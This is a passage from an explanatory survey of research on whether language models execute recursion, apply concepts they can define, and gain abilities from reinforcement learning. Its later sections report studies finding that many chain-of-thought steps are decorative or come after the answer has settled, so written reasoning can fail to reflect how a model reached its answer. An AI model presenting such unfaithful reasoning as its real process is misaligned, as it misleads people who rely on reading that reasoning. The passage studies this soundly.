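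The models differed most on the trees, where o1 scored 0.87 and the others each scored about 0.36. On naming the type and adding a layer, all four models scored between 0.53 and 1.0. The newest model, o1, did worst at recognising recursion. It labelled three of the 30 sentences non-recursive, while the other models got all 30 right. But every sentence was recursive, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes.

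A tree is harder to produce by a local edit than an extra clause is, because it has to show how all the parts of a sentence fit together. The tree scores are therefore better evidence than the added clauses that o1 could analyse nested structure. Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1 did better than the other models because of its chain of thought, but its training also differs from theirs, and the study did not test o1 without a chain of thought.

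One sentence that o1 extended was about a worldview expressed by prose that Nietzsche wrote. In o1's version, a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired wrote the prose. The extension correctly adds a third level of centre embedding, and the task did not require o1 to notice that the author had changed. Both studies apply the depth test, but they add only one or two levels, and neither tests dependence.

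### Following unfamiliar rules

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow a set of rules they have not seen before. The prompt contains an invented grammar and a string of invented words, and the model must decide whether the grammar can produce the string. Each rule either replaces a symbol with two others or turns it into a word. A recursive solution splits the string in two and repeats the check on each part.

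In one successful case, GPT-4.1 mini found this derivation for the string t30 t24 t24 t23 t4:

```
S → NT5 NT2
    NT5 → NT0 NT5               NT0 gives t30
          NT5 → NT0 NT5         NT0 gives t24
                NT5 → NT0 NT5   NT0 gives t24
                      NT5       gives t23
    NT2                         gives t4
```

The model used the rule NT5 → NT0 NT5 three times, each time on what the previous use had left. After finishing with NT5, it returned to the unfinished first line and checked that NT2 could supply t4. The written reasoning has the form of strict recursion, including the return to a suspended problem. The grammar was randomly generated, so the model is extremely unlikely to have seen this derivation before, although it had probably seen explanations of how to solve such problems.

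The researchers generated 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules that split a symbol in two, and strings of up to 50 words. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. OpenAI's o3 did best with 70.4 per cent, followed by GPT-4.1 mini with 63.4 and o4-mini with 59.2. The other five models scored between 47.9 and 54.1. All the models fell to around chance on the largest grammars, and most of the decline with string length occurred between five and fifteen words. The researchers tested the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

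To examine how the models reached their answers, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models into attempts to apply the rules and guesses based on superficial features, such as the length of the string. The share of rule-based attempts peaked at short strings and then fell quickly. The models' token use peaked at about a tenth of their limit and then fell as the strings got longer, although the number of steps in a correct general method has to grow faster than the string's length. OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token use followed a similar curve, and the researchers infer that they had also begun to guess.

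These results suggest that a model can apply a recursive method to small problems and abandon it on larger ones. Low accuracy on long strings doesn't show that the short derivations were fake. It also doesn't show a limit on depth, because RELIC varies length and grammar size without controlling the nesting. The derivation of a 50-word string can have from 6 to 49 levels of splitting. A high score wouldn't have proved strict recursion either, because a standard parsing method solves the task by iteration, filling in a table from single words up to longer stretches. RELIC applies the depth test loosely. It requires models to build on intermediate results, but nobody altered one to see whether the answer would change.

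A 2025 dispute over the Tower of Hanoi raised a related difficulty. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The usual solution is recursive. To move n disks, the player moves the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, used the puzzle, and Petty and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that even the best models often fail to carry out algorithms consistently. Critics replied that the list of moves soon becomes too long for a model to write out, and that models could instead write a short program to solve the puzzle.

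The objection about length is sound for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, but much weaker for eight, which take 255. Writing a program is a different task from listing the moves. The recursive program for the puzzle appears in many textbooks, and a model can write correct recursive code and still be wrong about its output, as GPT-4 was with the three names. A model could also produce a perfect list of moves by iteration, because a simple pattern determines which disk moves at each step. With three disks numbered from the smallest, the order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, and the disk's number depends only on how many times the step number can be halved evenly. To find out which method the model used, a tester would have to look at its written reasoning or change an intermediate position.

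### One level per call

RELIC let the models write as much as they needed. An experiment in the same paper as the Countdown study takes that option away. Zhang and colleagues gave eleven openly available models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a list of one-line functions such as these:

```
lamp(x) = x + 2
door(x) = lamp(x) + 3
bell(x) = door(x) + 1
```

The model then had to evaluate a call such as bell(4) by tracing bell back to door and door back to lamp, which gives 6, then 9, then 10. The depth d is the number of functions in the chain. Each prompt had 26 lines regardless of the chain's length, with two irrelevant functions and comment lines as filler. It also included four worked examples. The models could write at most eight tokens, so they had to follow the chain inside their forward passes.

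With a single call, accuracy dropped from between 88 and 100 per cent at depth 1 to at most 52 per cent at depth 4 and at most 15 per cent at depth 8. The depth 8 result may not reflect any successful tracing, because every function adds 1, 2 or 3. If these are equally likely, a model that always added 16 for the eight functions would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

The researchers then had a program split each chain. The program asked the model for lamp(4), replaced the line that defines lamp with the value the model returned, and asked for door(4) in a fresh context. At depth 8, this raised the accuracy of the eight models from the Qwen, Phi and Mistral families from 1–15 per cent to 43–99 per cent. Mistral Small still got 70 per cent right at depth 24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time on each call would get 43 per cent of eight-call chains right, so even the weakest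 of the eight models must have been fairly reliable on single steps.

Listing the chain from bell to door to lamp in the prompt for a single call changed accuracy by at most nine percentage points on average, so knowing the order of the calls was not enough. The researchers also tried giving two or three levels at a time to the four models that could reliably handle that many in one call. At depth 8, this took only three or four calls, but the models got 24 to 51 per cent right, compared with 43 to 99 per cent with one level per call.

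The three OLMo-2 models hardly gained from separate calls. At depth 8 they got 4 to 6 per cent right with separate calls and 0 to 3 per cent with one. At depth 2, splitting the question lowered their scores from 43–72 per cent to 37–59 per cent. Errors accumulating over several calls can explain only part of the drop. All eleven models got at least 88 per cent of single-function questions right. If the first of the two calls was about that accurate, the second must have failed at least a third of the time, although it also involved only one addition. A plausible reason is that these models had trouble with a list in which a number had replaced a function.

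As in He's study, the number of layers may not limit depth. In a companion experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on nested brackets, with between 2 and 12 layers and training depths of 2, 4, 6 or 8. The greatest depth a model could resolve at least half the time in one call increased with its training depth, from 2 levels to between 9 and 12, but did not systematically depend on the number of layers. The large models' low depth limit in a single call could likewise come from the depth of their training examples.

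The nested-call experiment applies the depth test directly. It also involves self-application, because each later call uses a number that the model itself returned. It probably involves dependence too, since a model that ignored those numbers could hardly get 99 per cent right at depth 8, but the experiment didn't check this by planting a wrong value. The program also decided where to split the chain and worked from the innermost function outwards, so the model never had to keep track of a larger problem while solving a smaller one. And because every function only adds a constant, a model could solve the problem by adding the right constants in any order. Functions that alternate between doubling and adding would be a stricter test, because the order would matter.

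### Models that call themselves

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave the splitting to the model. Their scaffold is related to the calls and returns of Yang and colleagues, but it works with existing models and is mainly meant for very long prompts. It stores the prompt as a variable in a Python programming environment and shows the model only basic information, such as the prompt's length and a short excerpt from the beginning. The model writes code to inspect the text and cut it into pieces. The code can send any piece to a language model, store the reply in another variable and combine many replies into an answer. After each round, the scaffold shows the model a short part of the code's printed output, and the model can write more code.

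The researchers set a maximum depth. At depth 0, the code can't call a model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary language model, which can't make calls of its own. From depth 2, a called model can get its own programming environment and call others. The default is depth 1, so in the main version the procedure doesn't really call itself. In the experiments with GPT-5, the calls went to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini.

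The effect of depth was clearest on two tasks. OOLONG requires a model to label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the labels, while OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
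| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On the pairs task, most of GPT-5's improvement came from the programming environment alone, without any model calls. Adding levels of calls improved results further, though the task has only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder did better with one level of calls than with none on these tasks, but worse with two or three. The researchers attribute this to errors in its code, which did more damage when the called models also had to write code. But on a task that required searching 1,000 documents, the same model's score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.7 at depth 3. Deeper calls can therefore help or harm, depending on the task and on how reliably the model writes each call.

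This scaffold comes closer to testing initiation than the other designs, because the model decides whether to call itself, what to ask and how often. But the model doesn't come up with the idea of calling itself. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), which uses the same kind of scaffold, the model's instructions begin with "You are a Recursive Language Model" and list the functions for making calls.

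More detailed instructions can make a large difference. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on long problems with interdependent parts. It solved 38.7 per cent alone, 50.6 per cent with the scaffold, and 65.6 per cent when the prompt also included hints on how to break the problems down. On the mathematics problems, the scaffold without hints lowered its score from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent, and adding the hints raised it to 32.0. The model could evidently carry out a decomposition that it often didn't find itself.

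Most calls in these tasks process pieces of the user's text, and only some build on earlier replies, so the scaffold also isn't mainly a way of reasoning about earlier reasoning. When the model's code adds up the replies, the final result depends on them because the computer runs the code. This doesn't show that the model would detect or use a changed result.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the study with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and compared depths 1 and 2. A second level of calls lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. On OOLONG, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 42.1 to 33.7 per cent and Kimi's from 60.0 to 55.0. On a simple search for a number hidden in a long text, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 85 to 70 per cent, while Kimi's stayed at 90. Both models had found the number every time without the scaffold.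 DeepSeek's average time for that search rose from 3.6 seconds without the scaffold to 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

The increase in time is too large to be due to chance, but the differences in accuracy are less certain. Wang ran each condition once with 20 questions, so each question is worth five percentage points. The apparent benefit of the first level for DeepSeek is also doubtful, because its score of zero on OOLONG without the scaffold came from long replies that contained the right answers in the wrong format.

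Many failures with the scaffold were also problems of format or endless checking, which have little to do with whether a model can solve a subproblem and return to the larger one. In a more relevant failure at depth 2, DeepSeek had to find the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text. The system made calls to search the text, but DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it must have known from its training.

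## Explaining a concept versus applying and extending it

Many of the layered structures people discuss with chatbots are concepts, such as a family tree or a legal rule with exceptions, rather than formal nesting. A model's training data usually includes many explanations of a well-known concept, so the model could explain it well just by reproducing them. To apply the concept to a new case, the model has to extend it beyond those explanations.

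### Correct definitions, wrong uses

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often models define a concept correctly and then misuse it. They argue that a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who believes that the three lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will both define the form wrongly and write faulty haiku.

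"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A model may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still fail on other questions about the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

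In the main experiment, the keystone was a single request for a definition. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, defined 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models then had to classify examples of each concept as genuine or not, generate new examples under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. For a haiku, the editing task might be to fill in a missing part of the poem.

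The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they did, they still misclassified about 28 per cent of examples and failed 40 per cent of the generation tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. The paper reports the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that random guessing between yes and no would score 1.

Results varied widely between domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated examples of psychological biases it had defined correctly, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. Each model had at most nine of these game theory tasks, and one may have been impossible. The researchers list a constraint for symmetric games that requires all the numbers in the two players' combined payoff table to be different, but in a symmetric game both players face the same choices and payoffs,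 so every payoff one player can get also appears for the other.

### Third cousins

In another experiment, when a model had answered an exam question correctly, the researchers asked it to write five related questions, answer them, and then grade the answers in separate queries. They also had the model plant subtle errors in answers, so that it could not do well by approving every answer.

In one example, a Claude model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which someone at a family reunion says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the two people would be third cousins. When the researchers asked the model to grade this answer, the model rejected it.

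The answer was right. Children of siblings are first cousins, and each further generation adds one to the number. If the two grandfathers were brothers, their children were first cousins, the dad and the mom are second cousins, and the speakers are third cousins. The model had extended the original question by one level and then failed to confirm its own result. A reader would reach opposite conclusions about whether it understood the concept depending on whether they saw only the answer or only the grade.

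Across all models, the grade differed from the expected one in about 31 per cent of cases. The researchers double this rate to 0.62 and call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that a mismatch means the model erred in either answering or grading, and that the test misses cases where the model approves a wrong answer. This argument applies to the original 31 per cent but not to the doubled figure, and it counts every slip as a misunderstanding.

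In a simpler test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified it as one or the other. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in 32 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But o3-mini's grades on its own exam questions differed from the expected grades more often than GPT-4o's did, so consistency on simple examples did not carry over to the harder exam questions.

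### From human errors to model errors

GPT-4o also explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then produced words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would give this combination of answers. A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study tested no people. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The post also understates the models' failures by halving all three error rates, when the researchers had doubled only the classification rate.

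Another weakness is that the formal framework counts a single mistake as a misunderstanding. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant text valid or invalid, and the model understands the concept only if its function matches the correct one everywhere. People make careless mistakes too, but the framework includes only their stable misconceptions.

Psychologists distinguish competence, the capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, from performance on a given occasion. A nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the material. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers are quick to question a model's successes but seldom ask whether something incidental caused its failures. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that specific failures prove the general absence of an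 ability only if the ability is all-or-nothing.

Models' errors seem to differ from people's on some tasks but not others. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed a few words in moral scenarios. People rated campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two as equally moral. But in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), one-word changes to problems about cause and effect led people and models to make similar mistakes.

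For the seven models in the Potemkin study, a correct definition was weak evidence that the model could use the concept, whether or not some people have the same problem.

### The gap in newer models

The closest follow-up on newer models is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026). It tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with their own earlier outputs, but did not repeat the original benchmark. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had produced a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when they had produced an invalid one.

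These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the concepts and prompts changed, which evidently makes a large difference. GPT-4o was the least consistent model in the 2025 experiment, but in the new one its answers were almost perfectly consistent on several similar tests.

A model can also agree with itself and be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of medical errors validated by physicians and found that more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of the errors. The comparison covers only ten models, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts the model would get wrong. One possible reason for the correlation across models is that some models readily approve whatever they are shown. In the self-application test, a model's approval of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it checked the reasoning.

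Other recent studies find that the gap between knowing and applying persists but varies greatly in size. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested models on stories about what characters know and believe. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified the characters' mental states 99.4 per cent of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions that required using those states to predict or judge behaviour. On another benchmark, no tested model had a gap larger than 8.5 percentage points. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, kept the required knowledge fixed while making it harder to apply. Among three Korean models' errors, the share that came from misapplying knowledge rose from 37.3 per cent at the easiest level to 76.9 per cent at the hardest.

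Part of the gap may come from answering without working through the problem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models recognise the acceptable answers to a question with how well they list them. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 were better at recognising than listing, but switching it on removed that difference where there was a rule the model could execute. But reasoning isn't a complete remedy. In the Potemkin study, DeepSeek-R1 classified examples somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long chain of thought, but did worse at editing.

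### A familiar procedure under an unfamiliar rule

A model may have seen both a concept's definition and thousands of worked examples. Experimenters can separate recalling a procedure from applying it by keeping the procedure and changing one of its assumptions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used this design in what it calls counterfactual tasks, one of which had models add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16.

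Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) uses the sum 75 + 48, which works out as follows:

```
Right column:  5 + 8     = thirteen = one nine and 4      write 4, carry 1
Left column:   7 + 4 + 1 = twelve   = one nine and 3      write 3, carry 1
Answer:        134
```

Base-10 addition gives 123. Addition in base 9 follows the same steps, except that the carry happens at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned the general steps can adapt them, while one that mainly recalls base-10 sums will tend to write 123, even if it explains bases correctly.

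The researchers also checked that the models understood the notation by asking them which number comes after a given one in each base. In base 9, for example, 40 comes after 38. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the full study gave eleven counterfactual tasks to GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The models showed some general ability but did consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions, which fits neither pure recall nor a fully general procedure.

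An unfamiliar rule can also make a task harder in ways unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse when experimenters shuffled it. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting along an unfamiliar list, which models did badly without a tool. The check on base 9 notation has a similar limit, because a model could know what follows 38 and still have trouble with carrying.

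Recent tests use longer and less familiar rules. In *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 received the program code and tables that determine whether a database's contents are legal. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 rejected all 50 illegal cases and named the right kind of violation in 41 of them, but it also rejected all 50 legal cases. It had misread parts of the rules, including a convention about how records start. One such misreading can cause many wrong answers, so the 50 wrong rejections are not independent evidence that the model couldn't follow rules.

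Such failures can disappear quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. Newer models no longer made most of the errors its researchers had documented in March 2026, so the researchers wrote 20 harder cases. Three of the four model configurations failed the same one of these cases.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to discover. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew from training. By September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. The earlier mistakes were therefore not a fixed limit of language models, but the higher score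 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better use of unfamiliar rules.

### Whether training adds new reasoning

If newer models extend concepts better, their training may have taught them something new or only made existing abilities more reliable. The dispute is mostly about reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. If the model never succeeds, it gets no reward to learn from.

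Researchers often study this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves B. The expected scores are:

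| Attempts per problem | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts at a problem, but worse when given many. This held for several families of models, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used, and the researchers concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. By contrast,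 distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, could add new patterns of reasoning.

Success after many attempts can be due to luck, though. A model that guesses at random among ten possible answers will almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. A high pass@100 therefore shows that the base model can reach the right answer, but not that it can do so by reasoning.

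Yuan, Chen and colleagues defend the opposing view in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), whose subtitle states that models learn new skills by composing old ones. Their model already has the separate skills, which can be thought of as computing f and computing g. According to the summary in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning can then teach the model to combine them. To compute f(g(x)), the model must use its own result for g(x) as the input to f, so this kind of composition involves both dependence and self-application.

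The two findings can both be true, partly because the same improvement, measured by pass@k, can look like greater reliability on short problems and a new ability on long ones. Suppose training raises the probability of completing each step correctly from 0.3 to 0.95. The success rate on two-step problems rises from 9 to 90 per cent, but the base model would almost certainly solve such a problem within 100 attempts, so pass@100 would show almost no gain. On eight-step problems, the success rate rises from less than 0.01 per cent to 66 per cent, and the base model would have less than a 1 per cent chance of solving such a problem within 100 attempts.

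The studies also use different problems. A base model has already seen many of the skill combinations in an ordinary mathematics benchmark, so few of them are new. Researchers who design the individual skills themselves can make sure the combinations are new.

However, composition doesn't always emerge. *Select and Improve* tested chains of small problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the researchers first showed a model worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning greatly improved its results on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning didn't help, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the finding by Yuan and colleagues. A possible explanation is that a model has to sometimes combine skills successfully before rewards can strengthen the habit.

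### Harder, combined and new

*OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, distinguishes three ways of generalising beyond the training examples: solving harder problems of a familiar kind (exploratory), combining skills learned separately (compositional), and finding a different strategy (transformative).

The series defined earlier by f(0) = 1 and f(n) = 2f(n−1) + 1 illustrates all three kinds of generalisation. A model trained to compute values up to f(10) would generalise in the exploratory sense if it repeated the steps to reach f(20). If it also knew how to find remainders, it would have to compose the two skills to find the remainder when f(20) is divided by 7. It would generalise in the transformative sense if it discovered the direct formula 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, but it would then no longer be recursing. The depth test therefore mainly measures exploratory generalisation.

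In OMEGA's experiments, reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69 per cent, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These experiments deliberately excluded combined problems from training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for models to combine them. OMEGA's failures may be partly due to what the models were trained on, and a developer who trains on long, varied problems could get better results.

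### Requested and unrequested extension

Base 9 also illustrates the difference between rewording, extending on request and extending without a request. A model that explains that base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8 is rewording what it has read. If it works out that 75 + 48 is 134 in base 9, it is extending on request, because the user has named the rule and the operation but not the result. If the user asks for 75 + 49 in base 9, the same steps give 135, but the question contains a mistake because base 9 has no digit 9. A model that points this out is extending without a request, because the user didn't ask whether the question was valid.

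A test can miss such extensions if it accepts only one form of answer. When the Potemkin study asked models for game theory examples, a program checked whether each answer was a valid game. If a model had replied that no symmetric game can have all its payoffs different, it would have shown a better understanding of the concept than the prompt did, but the program would probably have marked the reply wrong.

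An experimenter can estimate how much a request contributes by giving the same task with and without a hint. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) did this in Minecraft, where models had to discover how the game's circuits work and then build them. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 26.0 per cent of tasks. Hints about what to investigate, such as how quickly a signal fades, roughly doubled every model's success rate without revealing the solution. The models could often make and use a discovery once told what to investigate, but hadn't thought to investigate it themselves.

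## Whether later reasoning depends on the earlier written steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's chains of thought short or planted mistakes in them to see whether its answers changed. The chain changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems but less than 10 per cent on three sets of science questions. On most tasks, larger models relied on their chains less.

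Even when a chain of reasoning affects the answer, many of its steps may not, so newer studies test for dependence one step at a time.

### Scoring each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, give every reasoning step a True-Thinking Score. They stop the chain right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave after its full chain. Then they shift the numbers in the step by 1, 2 or 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and record the probability again.

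Altering a step may have no effect because the steps before it already support the answer. The researchers therefore make the same comparison a second time, after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps as well. The score is the average size of the two differences, whichever direction they go in. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| | Step intact | Step altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
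| Earlier steps intact | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The score is (0.05 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.225. The model barely depends on this step when the rest of the chain is sound, but the step can lead it to the answer when the rest is flawed.

Zhao and colleagues treat a score of 0.005 or less as a sign that a step is decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, over 30 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored that low. For the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60 per cent. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. When a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 worked on problems from AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4 per cent of its steps scored above 0.3.

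Steps in which a model checks its own work can be decorative too. In one example, a model finds that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14. It then writes "Wait", recalculates the value to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005. The low scores are less surprising because the check only confirmed an answer the model already had. But when the researchers altered the earlier steps and left the model's own correct check in place, the model sometimes still gave a wrong answer instead of using the check's result.

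The score is biased against early steps, because the researchers make the model answer immediately after the step they are testing. If a problem takes ten steps, the model probably can't answer it after the second, whether that step is right or wrong. The second step then scores close to zero even if the ninth would have used its result. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average, and the estimated share of decorative steps could be too high as a result.

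Deleting steps gives some further evidence. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from chains by Nemotron3-Super-120B and asked the model to answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. However, the remaining steps may contain results that the deleted ones produced. If the third line of a chain says that a radius is 12, the model can read the 12 without the first two lines, but it might not have been able to write the third line without them. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) distinguishes whether a step was useless to generate from whether the model still needs it to reach the answer.

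A training experiment avoids this problem, because the model had to write the shorter chain itself. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own chains with half the steps removed. On new MATH problems, it then used an average of 488 tokens instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. The paper describes this as a 66 per cent reduction, but the token counts fall by only a third. The model could evidently reach the same accuracy without much of what it used to write.

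The researchers also tried to switch a model's use of a step on and off by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations. The pattern was the average difference between the activations for high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They added it while a model processed an altered step that had not previously stopped it from answering correctly. On one set of competition problems, this made the small distilled model answer wrongly in 55 per cent of such cases, compared with 4 per cent for a random pattern of the same size. The effect was weaker in a distilled Llama model. Subtracting the pattern made models ignore misleading steps, but random patterns often did too.

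When a model had written a correct check but not used it, steering the model to use the check recovered the right answer up to 51 per cent of the time. So an identically worded step can affect the answer in one run but not in another.

### Where the answer settles

Altered text may confuse a model in ways that have little to do with the step being tested. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) mainly shortens the reasoning chain instead. The researchers cut the chain after each sentence, force the model to answer, and record the answer and the model's confidence in it. Confidence tends to stay low and then jump. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. Answers forced after that sentence almost always match the model's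 final answer.

Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. The problems covered mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

These figures exclude every chain for a problem that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain that raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5. Reasoning helped in the remaining chains, so the selection partly guarantees that some of the text before the boundary matters. The selection also leaves out some idle text, because the model could have stopped before its first sentence on the problems it could answer straight away.

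Scalena and colleagues compared the two sides of the boundary by changing a fraction of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains for AIME problems and forcing the model to answer again. The table shows how often it still gave its original answer.

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 61% | 95% |
| 50 per cent | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because when the researchers altered numbers after the boundary, the model could still read the intact first part, which was enough by itself to produce the answer. When they altered numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no intact reasoning to use. The text after the boundary had much less influence, but altering half of its numbers still changed the answer in 28 per cent of runs.

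Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Much of this text is hedging and rechecking. But if a check had overturned the model's answer, confidence in the new answer would usually have jumped at that check or later, and the boundary would have moved with it. The checks after the boundary are therefore mostly ones that confirmed the answer. A check can be real even if it changes nothing, as when someone adds up a bill a second time and gets the same total. Whether a model's check is real depends on what the model would have done if its answer had been wrong.

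The text before the boundary contains better evidence that models use their earlier reasoning. In many chains, gpt-oss-20b favoured one or more temporary answers, with an average probability of 0.69, before switching away from them. These chains were more than twice as long as chains that went straight to the final answer. In a typical pair of chains sampled for the same MATH problem, 71 per cent of the distinct temporary answers appeared in both chains.

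This pattern is hard to explain if the model settles on an answer at the start and then writes filler. But it doesn't quite show that the model considered and rejected each guess. A model forced to answer halfway through a calculation may give the last intermediate result, such as a subtotal, and subtotals would also recur across chains. Even then, the forced answer would reflect the written work.

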